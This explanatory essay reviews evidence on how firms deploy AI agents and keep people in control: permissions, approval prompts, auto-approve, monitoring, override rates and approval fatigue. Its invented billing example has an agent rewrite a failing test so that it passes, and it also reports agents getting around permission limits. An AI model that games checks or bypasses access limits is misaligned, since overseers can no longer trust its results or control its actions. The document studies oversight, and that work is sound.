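# How firms deploy AI agents and keep humans in control: the evidence from 2024 to 2026

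## What it means for a firm to keep an AI agent under control

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, choosing its own next steps. Firms use agents for work such as fixing software, handling IT requests and filing expenses. An agent changes files, runs commands and sends messages, so its mistakes affect the firm's systems and sometimes its customers. The firm therefore has to decide what the agent may do on its own, and who or what can stop it when it goes wrong.

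Definitions of an AI agent vary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for firms from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes agents by some common features, namely a degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells agents that run on them, puts more weight on self-direction in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. The company's usage research, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses a looser definition that covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Its figures may therefore include some fairly rigid systems that other people would call automation scripts with a model inside.

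A chatbot takes a question and returns text, and a person takes any further action. An agent makes a plan and then issues a tool call, which is one action taken through a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The result comes back to the model, which adjusts the plan and issues the next call. This loop repeats until the task is done or the agent stops to ask a question. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't have the cap amount, so it asks whether it should look up the expense policy, a step nobody wrote in advance.

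An AI agent consists of a model and three other components: a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools, and the environment in which it all runs. A firm that buys its model from a vendor has little control over the model but considerable control over the other components. IMDA distinguishes two things a firm can adjust there: the range of actions open to the agent and how freely it decides among them. An agent with broad access that must follow a strict procedure poses a different risk from one that has narrow access but can decide for itself how to act.

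### One task, from instruction to deployment

In an invented example, a subscription company sometimes charges customers twice when they change plans mid-month. An engineer asks an agent to find and fix the bug.

Before an agent does anything, the firm can control it by limiting its permission scope, which is the set of files, systems and actions it is technically able to use. Here the agent can read and change the billing code and run the tests, but it has no credentials for the customer database or the live servers. Writing "don't touch the live servers" in the instructions instead would be much weaker, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but can't use a password it doesn't have. IMDA advises firms to prefer the technical limit for this reason. In practice, people differ in how much effort they put into setting permissions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*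 (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had barely looked at the settings.

Next, the engineer can ask to see the agent's plan before it acts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which the user edits and approves the whole plan at once. If the agent proposes to round the invoice totals differently, an engineer who knows the billing system can see that this misses the cause. Correcting a paragraph of the plan takes less work than correcting forty lines of code.

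The agent then reads files, usually limited only by its permission scope. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese company Tencent describes in IMDA's framework, can read files without asking anyone.

At the editing stage, many products introduce an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit lasts for the session. The engineer may also be able to turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without a person approving each action.

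The agent needs the command line to run the tests, so CodeBuddy asks for permission again. This time the user can make the approval permanent for the project or the command. This saved permission is called an allow rule. Its weakness is that a later command may resemble the approved one but do something else. In Tencent's example, someone has taken a command that fetches documentation and attached a second command that writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can require new approval in that case. Other products use an automated reviewer, a separate AI classifier that allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

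Suppose a test fails and the agent rewrites the test so that it passes, instead of repairing the billing code. The edit is within the agent's permission scope, and the engineer has already approved edits for the session. The engineer could still catch it through live monitoring, which means watching the agent's actions as they happen and interrupting. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched in real time. They mostly gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly. One found that an agent that had gone wrong didn't recover when redirected, so stopping it and starting over was simpler.

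Once the agent finishes and proposes its change, the main safeguard is post hoc review, which means checking an agent's output after the work is done. One developer in the interviews read and approved every line. Several others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, but that approach fails here because the agent has changed the test.

The last step is deployment, when the new code starts billing real customers. The firm can add an approval prompt here or bar the agent from deploying code at all. Dayos, a company that builds business automation, bars the agent that handles its own IT requests from deploying to live systems. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves the safest 60% of tickets without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample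 every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer's approval. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include the deployments.

If the wrong invoices still go out, somebody has to answer for them. Making a named person accountable doesn't block a tool call, but it gives that person a reason to read the change carefully and the authority to narrow the agent's permissions next time. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides this responsibility for an agent system that drafts reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and proper oversight, a technical team is accountable for design and monitoring, and specialists must check a draft before they use it.

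### The controlling network

Control in that story depends on the engineer, the colleague who reviews the change, the test suite, the access rules, the vendor who chose the default settings and the manager who decides how much time a review may take. None of these is enough alone. Together they form a controlling network, meaning the people, rules, software limits and institutions that can stop, correct or answer for what an agent does.

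The idea comes from social studies of technology, where researchers have long held that a tool's effects depend on the people and institutions around it. Russell and Williams (2002), in *Glossary*, describe an "actor network" as a web of associations among artefacts, people, texts and other elements that gradually becomes stable. In one of the best-known examples, Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, described a car that flashed a light and sounded an alarm until the driver buckled up. The warning leaves the decision with the driver. Engineers could instead wire the ignition to the belt so that the car won't start, but in Latour's telling the irritated driver then has a mechanic disconnect the wire. An AI agent's written instructions resemble the alarm, and its permission scope resembles the wired ignition. An engineer who gets tired of prompts and turns on auto-approve is like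 the driver who has the wire disconnected.

Latour's other example is a door that visitors leave open. A porter can close it, but one who has been reliable for two months may still fail the next day. A mechanical closer doesn't tire, but a crude one slams in people's faces. Designers of agent controls face a similar trade-off. A person approving actions can use judgement but can also stop paying attention, while an access rule applies constantly but blocks some harmless work.

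These are illustrations, not measurements, but there is fieldwork behind the general idea. *Same technology, different outcome?* (Hunter, 2010) re-analysed Barley's classic 1986 study of two similar radiology departments that brought in the same kind of scanner and ended up with very different structures. Two firms that buy the same agent may likewise end up with very different degrees of control over it, and no one can tell which firm has more from a list of the product's safety features.

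### Turning control into something one can observe

We can test whether a firm has an AI agent under control by asking three specific questions. At how many points can someone or something other than the agent stop an action? How often does that happen? When it does, does it catch errors?

Checking the first part means reading settings and procedures, while checking the second requires records of what people did. IMDA suggests that firms track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. It warns that a low override rate or a very quick response may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

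It may also be a sign of a good agent, and this is why the third part can't be skipped. Let *e* be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and *f* the share of sound actions that the reviewer stops anyway. Then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Assuming for simplicity that *f* is zero, an override rate of 2% could mean that the agent errs 2% of the time and the reviewer catches every error. It could also mean that the agent errs 20% of the time and the reviewer catches one error in ten, so 18% of all actions are wrong and go through. The firm's records look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to know independently which actions were wrong.

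A person with a working stop button can still fail to stop anything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it. The other two conditions are self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to prevent the harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a later study of how to design oversight interfaces, kept all four and added advice on making the work meaningful and motivating. In the billing case, an engineer who doesn't understand the rewritten test has causal power without epistemic access. If the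 deployment has already started when the prompt appears, the engineer has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to influence the system.

We can now distinguish three changes that people often treat as one when they say a firm is or isn't losing control.

A firm may have fewer controls. It drops the approval prompt for edits and puts nothing in its place.

A firm might remove an approval prompt but also confine the agent to an isolated copy of the system and require a second engineer to review every change before deployment. People would then approve fewer actions, but the firm may well be safer.

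A firm may also have controls that do not work. For example, a permission prompt still appears, but the engineer clicks "allow" within a second every time, without reading it.

The number of approvals falls in the first two firms and holds steady in the third, where nobody checks anything. So although this number is among the easiest things to measure, it can't show on its own whether control is getting weaker.

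### What each kind of evidence can see

Usage logs can cover a large amount of agent activity. Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms use to build on its models, and on separate samples from Claude Code. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Logs record what people did without relying on their memory. They show auto-approve settings, interruptions and the length of each turn, which runs from a person's instruction to the agent's next stop. Researchers also use them to sort work into augmentation, where the person and the AI go back and forth, and automation, where the person hands the task over.

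Anthropic's logs have large limitations, most of which the company acknowledges. The most important is that they cover only one company's customers. On its API, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but can't link them into sessions. The logs also omit any review that a customer's staff do in another system, and Anthropic can't reliably tell real work from security tests. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, such as coding. A Claude model classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it. In validation, the model sometimes labeled work as having human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds.

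Surveys of practitioners can cover several vendors and include things that logs don't record, such as who approves a deployment. The 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that agents in production tend to be simple and to work under human supervision. But survey answers are self-reported, and a manager who says that staff review all agent output may be describing the policy rather than what staff do.

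Interviews are better than logs for learning why people act as they do. Dhanorkar and colleagues learned by asking that a developer may skip reading the code because the plan looked sensible, which would be hard to learn from a log. But they spoke to only 17 people, in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers and heavy users of agents, and 12 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Interviews like these can establish that a practice exists, but not how common it is.

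Only experiments directly test whether a control catches errors, because the researcher can plant errors and count how many get through. But experiments are less realistic. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks. Someone looking for mistakes in a one-hour study may be more alert than an engineer on the two-hundredth prompt of the week, or less careful because no customer will get a wrong invoice.

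Company case studies, such as those from Tencent and Dayos, are even weaker evidence. They describe how a firm designed its controls, usually in terms that favour the firm, and seldom report how often anyone used them.

Much of this material comes from companies that sell agents. Anthropic profits when customers trust agents with more work, and it ends its February 2026 study by advising policymakers against rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." That may be right, but the study counted approvals and interruptions without measuring how many harmful actions either prevented. The counts are still usable, and Anthropic published them along with their defects, but its commercial interest is a reason to be more careful about drawing the advice from them, particularly while outsiders have no access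 to the logs.

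## The view that firms keep agents on short, supervised tasks

One view is that firms will keep control of AI agents because the agents' mistakes cost them money. If an agent charges customers twice, the company has to issue refunds, use staff time to fix the problem and probably lose some of the customers. After that, a manager won't give the next agent a bigger job until it has done well at a smaller one.

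The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so because people first had to reorganize their work. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their factories around it. They predict that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

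Narayanan and Kapoor expect a new system to start where errors do little harm and to get access to more important decisions only after it has performed reliably. A system with bad judgement would therefore fail early. In their example, a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner shuts it down and redesigns it, so it is never given a job where the same fault would be a disaster. They think firms will still feel an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but that the added risk will hold firms back because larger tasks are harder to follow and control.

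People who hold this view expect firms to rely more on audits, monitoring, narrow access rights, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions than on human approval of everything an agent does. They think that reviewing every action loses most of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers start approving actions without checking them, or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. A firm that drops its approval prompts still fits this view if other controls replace them.

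The argument only works if the firm bears the cost of its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, noting that garment makers, meatpackers and steamboat companies all raced to cut corners on safety while other people paid for the accidents. Regulation ended those races by making the companies pay. Their favourable example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety practices helped cause these results, although a handful of companies is too few to establish that. Their unfavourable example is social media, where it is very hard to trace a harm back to a recommendation algorithm and companies have arguably neglected safety.

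The commercial argument is convincing for errors that show up quickly, such as a double charge, which appears on a customer's bank statement within days. It is much weaker for code that works today but that nobody on the team understands. That code may cost the firm a lot in two years, and by then it may be impossible to show that the agent was to blame.

Firms can also discover plain errors too late. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate when Epic validated it, then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why organizations adopt complex models slowly, but hospitals had already adopted this one.

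### What deployed agents looked like in 2025

The best evidence for the view is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at several American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It isn't wholly independent of the industry, because Google, Amazon, IBM and other companies supported it with gifts, but it covers many firms and no single vendor controlled the data. Between April and November 2025 the researchers did 20 case studies, interviewing the engineers behind each system for 30 to 90 minutes. They also collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main results come from only the 86 responses about deployed systems, meaning those in production or in a pilot.

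Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. A step is roughly one action the agent takes by itself. About 74% of teams relied on people to evaluate the agent's output. About 93% of the agents served human users, and the rest served other software.

Every survey question was optional, so these percentages come from small and unequal numbers of answers: 60 on steps, 31 on evaluation and 67 on users. Even if the 60 had been a random sample, the 68% would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 56% to 79%.

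The 74% figure is also weaker evidence of supervision than it looks. Pan and colleagues write in their summary that these agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, and 52% used an AI model as a judge. The interviews also show that people check output both during development and after launch, so a team could have selected human evaluation even if its experts only tested the agent before launch.

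Pan and colleagues take the 93% figure to mean that people can oversee the agents directly. That's reasonable for the 52% of agents whose main users are the firm's own employees. But another 40% serve outside customers, and a customer chatting with a company's support agent usually can't see its tool calls or stop them.

The interviews are more convincing than the percentages because they show how teams restrict their agents. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team set the sequence of tasks in advance. One AI agent used in insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but can't change the order or do something else. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) where the agent's code had to pass automated checks before going any further.

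Teams also kept their agents' permissions narrow. Six gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses outages and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments. Another built a layer of simplified tools so its agent never touched the live systems directly. One team tried to give its agent the same access rights as the employee using it but had trouble, because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

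These teams deliberately gave up capability. They told the interviewers that agents plan differently from one run to the next and fail more often on complex problems, and that long runs are slow. A more basic problem was that the teams often couldn't tell whether an agent was right without asking an expert. Compilers and test suites can catch a coding agent's mistakes, but a mistake by an agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Three quarters of the case-study teams had no standard set of test cases with known answers. Without one, a person checking the work at the end of a short run may be the firm's only way to catch errors. There is usually time for that check, since 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

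The interviewed teams gave security less attention than correct output. They mostly treated it as a by-product of the design, for example because a read-only agent can't change anything. But a read-only agent can still show a customer's medical record to the wrong person, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, though that figure is based on fewer than 30 answers.

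### When an agent is worth deploying

In *READY or Not* (September 2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues turned the commercial argument into something a firm can calculate. They work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to companies that build or use AI and so has an interest in firms evaluating their agents more. Under their procedure, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), the firm first decides how reliable the work must be. It then looks for the cheapest human-review rule that lets the agent and the reviewers reach that target together, and tests the rule on cases that weren't used to choose it.

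In the simplest version the agent finishes every case, and the firm either accepts the result or sends it to a reviewer. Let *s* be the share of cases that go to a reviewer, *a* the agent's accuracy on the cases the firm accepts unread, and *h* the reviewer's success rate on the others. Then

reliability = (1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *h*.

The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus *s* times the cost of a review.

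Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims and an agent that gets 800 of them right. Reviewers reach the right answer on 95% of the claims they see, and the insurer wants 90% right overall. The agent costs $2 a claim. A review costs $6, the same as having an employee handle the claim without the agent.

If the insurer picks claims for review at random, it has to review about 667 of them to get 900 right. The reviewers get 95% of those right, and the agent gets 80% of the other 333 right. The agent costs $2,000 and the reviewers cost about $4,000. Employees working alone would cost the same $6,000 and, if they are as accurate as the reviewers, would get 950 right, so the insurer has no reason to deploy this agent.

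Now suppose the agent states how confident it is in each answer, the insurer reviews only the 300 claims with the lowest confidence, and these contain 115 of the agent's 200 errors. The 700 unchecked claims then contain 85 errors, so 615 are right. The reviewers get 285 of their 300 right, so the total is again 900, but the bill is now $3,800. The agent is no more accurate, but it is now worth using because the insurer can use its stated confidence to choose which claims to review.

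All of this assumes that the reviewers check the agent's work. If they accept whatever the agent wrote, reliability stays at 80% no matter how many claims they open, and the insurer still pays $6 for each one.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 16 agent systems and 750 cases of clinical auditing. In a typical case, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the GPT-5.4 system's cases but only 29.6% of the Sonnet 5 system's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had only five different levels of stated confidence, and the system could meet the target only if people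 reviewed every case.

The study demonstrates a method and doesn't show what any hospital does. No clinician reviewed the cases, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. The 76% target is also very low, since it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. When the researchers raised the target to 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. Most of that result follows from the set-up, so it is weak support for the idea that people must check nearly everything. The researchers chose each rule with a five-point safety margin, so a target of 85% meant reaching 90% on the cases used to choose the rule, which was exactly the success rate they had assumed for reviewers. With better reviewers, a smaller share of cases would need review.

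The test also covers only work that someone can check after the agent has finished, such as an audit report. It doesn't suit tasks where the agent has already emailed the customer by then, and Chatrath and colleagues leave cases where a person steps in partway to future work.

### Whether better models remove the reason for short tasks

The limits that Pan and colleagues recorded date from 2025. Half of the teams they interviewed mentioned using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were then the leading models. By September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues were testing Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. If a team stops its agent after eight steps because the agent tends to go wrong on the ninth, a better model removes the reason for that limit. An agent that got 900 of the insurer's claims right would meet the target without any review.

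When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to their data, the typical agent ran for more steps before a person intervened. They conclude that teams experiment with high autonomy and then tighten the limits for production. That may be right, but the 2025 prototypes may also become products in 2026 with their autonomy intact, and a one-time survey can't show which explanation is correct.

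The sample is another problem because the researchers found respondents through Berkeley events, an online course, a meetup and their own professional networks, and the case-study teams were mostly in the Americas. A team that barely supervises its agent may also be less willing to describe it to researchers. Pan and colleagues advise treating the results as qualitative evidence about how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

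Narayanan and Kapoor have since tested whether agents are becoming reliable enough for longer tasks with less supervision. In February 2026 Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported results in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* for agents built on 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 18 months. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked the agents how sure they were of their answers. Accuracy had risen substantially, but reliability had improved only modestly. Agents often failed tasks they had already solved under identical conditions. Newer models broke fewer explicit rules, though financial errors such as incorrect charges remained common.

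The agents did worst at recognizing their own mistakes. On one of the two benchmarks, most models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones no better than chance. In the clinical audits, all 16 systems did slightly better than chance, but the more accurate systems were no better at spotting their errors than the others. Switching to a more accurate model therefore reduces errors, but the firm may still not know which cases to check. That keeps review expensive for any firm that needs higher accuracy than the agent can reach alone.

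Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they could be wrong if accuracy gets high enough, because a firm may then not care that the few remaining errors are unpredictable. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for it. They also acknowledge that if the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't believe it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. That expectation is a guess, and newer models have come out since they ran the tests.

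In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, written with three colleagues on this occasion, that agents can now work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They were discussing Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, but objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't made clear what counted as human intervention. Both objections matter for a statistic like "ten steps before a person intervenes". An agent may run for days because people have become careless or because they spent weeks writing its instructions, and the number of steps doesn't distinguish between the two.

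Other critics reject the whole outlook. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly. The group also denies that outside controls can make AI safe enough without alignment, which means successfully giving the AI the aims its makers intended.

The main reply to the argument from better models is that someone still has to answer for what the agent does, because an agent can't pay damages or lose its job. Narayanan and Kapoor put the main responsibility for preventing accidents on the companies that develop and deploy AI, and want regulation to fill the gaps where the market doesn't punish carelessness. Some firms are also legally required to keep a person in charge. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, even after agents become easier to evaluate. The World Economic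 Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes that firms write an authorization profile for each deployment, so that they can audit and enforce what an agent may do, but this proposal isn't evidence that firms do so.

The survey itself poses a difficulty for this reply. When Pan and colleagues asked what was hardest about building agents, 38% put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Another 17% put compliance and user trust first, and only 3% chose transparency and governance, which covers accountability. The question had just 29 answers, mostly from engineers, and a company's lawyers might have answered quite differently. A low rank also doesn't mean that a topic is unimportant. Still, the people who set the step limits mostly seem to have been worried about whether the agent worked, and better models would relieve that worry.

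Liability gives the insurer a reason to care how many claims go wrong and to have someone in charge of them, but it also doesn't require short tasks. If auditing a sample of finished claims catches as many errors as stopping the agent every ten steps, and costs less, a liable firm will choose the audit. The commercial argument therefore supports the view that firms will keep control of their agents much more strongly than it supports the view that they will keep tasks short.

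## The view that human control is wearing away

A firm that pays for its agents' errors has good reason to have people supervise the agents, but those people may get worse at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent causes this decline, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a firm can lose control of its agents even if it keeps every approval prompt.

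Their position paper uses other people's studies to defend a claim and propose remedies, and it reports no new experiment. Passi and Singh (2026) make a related case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society and based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The fallacy is to think that placing a person in a workflow is enough to make the system accountable. Passi co-wrote both works and the developer interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so the agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation.

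### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Mitchell and colleagues take their core argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on operators of automated industrial plants and aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't automate, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs, but automation ironically makes people worse at both.

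An operator who takes over from a computer needs skills that fade without use. Someone who ran a plant by hand for years and then watched a computer run it may be a beginner again. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to find this out, but nobody has that time in an emergency.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Having operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

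Not all of this applies to AI agents. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while an engineer can leave a suspicious code change until the next morning. Bainbridge wrote that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". Checking finished work should therefore suit people better than intervening while an agent is working, provided the firm gives them time to do it.

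### How ordinary use could weaken oversight

The process starts when agents produce more than a person can read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents were asked to work together to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages over this trivia question, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read.

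A user who skips the log and checks only the answer can miss a bad method, because the answer may still be right. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly's data for the whole group, and because that fly happened to be close to average, the result passed. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Cases like this show that supervising agents is hard, but showing that people get worse at it would require following the same people over time.

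Next, approval becomes a habit. When an agent asks for permission dozens of times a day and nearly every request is harmless, people stop reading the requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Anthropic has some interest in making this point, since it offers an automated reviewer as a replacement for human approval.

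Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on auto-approve. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. People don't report the many sessions in which auto-approve did no harm, so these counts can't show how risky the setting is.

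Firms may be abandoning prompts too. Krishna (2026), in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, reports a JumpCloud survey that found the share of organizations requiring human review of high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. JumpCloud sells software for managing access to company systems, so it benefits from alarm about this decline. The survey also describes firms deliberately dropping a control, rather than a control becoming less effective with use, and some of those firms may have replaced it.

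Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike fatigue, it can affect a rested reviewer, who may read a request carefully and still approve a bad action because the agent proposed it. Mitchell and colleagues rely here on experiments with older decision aids and on chatbot studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. People who supervise agents probably have the same bias, but we can't infer from those studies how strong it is.

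The person then loses track of the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. When everyone then had to extend their code without the agent, most of the agent users' advantage disappeared. This is good evidence that people lose track of work an agent does for them, although the agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026, and students working for extra credit have less reason than employees to understand what they submit.

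Skills are supposed to decline over months, and this step has the least evidence from agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, a review of students' use of chatbots, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. They also cite the developer interviews, but those didn't test anyone's skills. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a company survey of 132 engineers in which respondents raised concerns about losing skills, but those concerns don't show that their skills had declined.

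A controlled study by Anthropic comes closer. Participants did a 35-minute coding task with or without an AI assistant in a sidebar, then took a quiz. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower, as *Agents That Teach* (2026) notes, and those who handed over all the coding did worst. But the quiz measured how much people learned from one task, so it doesn't show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

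Failing to learn could still matter a great deal later. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, similarly predicts that firms that hire no junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. That is probably too strong, since firms can start hiring again, but it takes years to train someone to judge an agent's code.

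In the last step, the person is least able to intervene when it matters most. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls nearly the same chain, from volume to lost skills, "oversight saturation". Mitchell and colleagues infer the last step from the earlier ones and from Bainbridge, without a study of agents that tests it. They also suggest, as a possibility and not a finding, that the process could reinforce itself. If AI companies treat approvals as a sign of success when they train models, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose plans are easy to skim.

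Even if every step of this argument is right, more errors won't necessarily get through. If *e* is again the share of actions that are wrong and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer stops, then the share of all actions that are wrong and go ahead is *e* × (1 − *c*). Suppose a better model cuts *e* from 20% to 2%, while the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, goes from catching 80% of them to catching 10%. The share of all actions that are wrong and go ahead still falls, from 4% to 1.8%. One objection is that the remaining errors will be the rare and unfamiliar ones, where a skilled person is most needed. This is a much more serious worry when an error could delete a customer database than when it would mislabel an invoice.

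### The proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want AI companies to build products that keep people thinking, and they want firms to organize work so that people stay competent.

One of their proposals is to add deliberate friction to reviews. To counter automation bias, a reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation or, before approving a risky action, say what evidence would change their mind. To save reviewers' attention for these decisions, the agent could submit related changes in one batch, and software could check anything that needs no judgement.

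Firms would also enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Training would include regular practice at doing the work without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should review an agent's work if they benefit from its approval, and that firms should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

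Better interfaces could restore some awareness of what the agent is doing. Passi and Singh's best example is a simple plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, a scientist can see at a glance that the analysis has gone wrong. But if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, the plot still looks plausible.

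Mitchell and colleagues report no test of these remedies in a firm that uses agents, and they invite researchers to evaluate them. They cite a 2021 experiment in which making people think harder about an AI system's advice reduced their overreliance on it, but that system wasn't an agent. They also note that users may dislike being made to do this.

They also suggest setting limits in advance on what an agent may do without approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which users wrote these rules themselves. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each step did. Only 16 of them were in the rule-writing group, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. The experiment may also overstate how well step-by-step approval works, because participants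 had less time to tire of prompts than they would in a year at work.

Some remedies may work against each other. Rotating reviewers keeps them fresh, but it moves them just as they are learning an agent's weaknesses. Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Planting only a few errors and revealing them later might avoid this problem, and would give the firm a direct estimate of *c*. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's idea to the standard remedies, including training, procedures and design, each of which can add to the problem.

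### Whether people learn to supervise better

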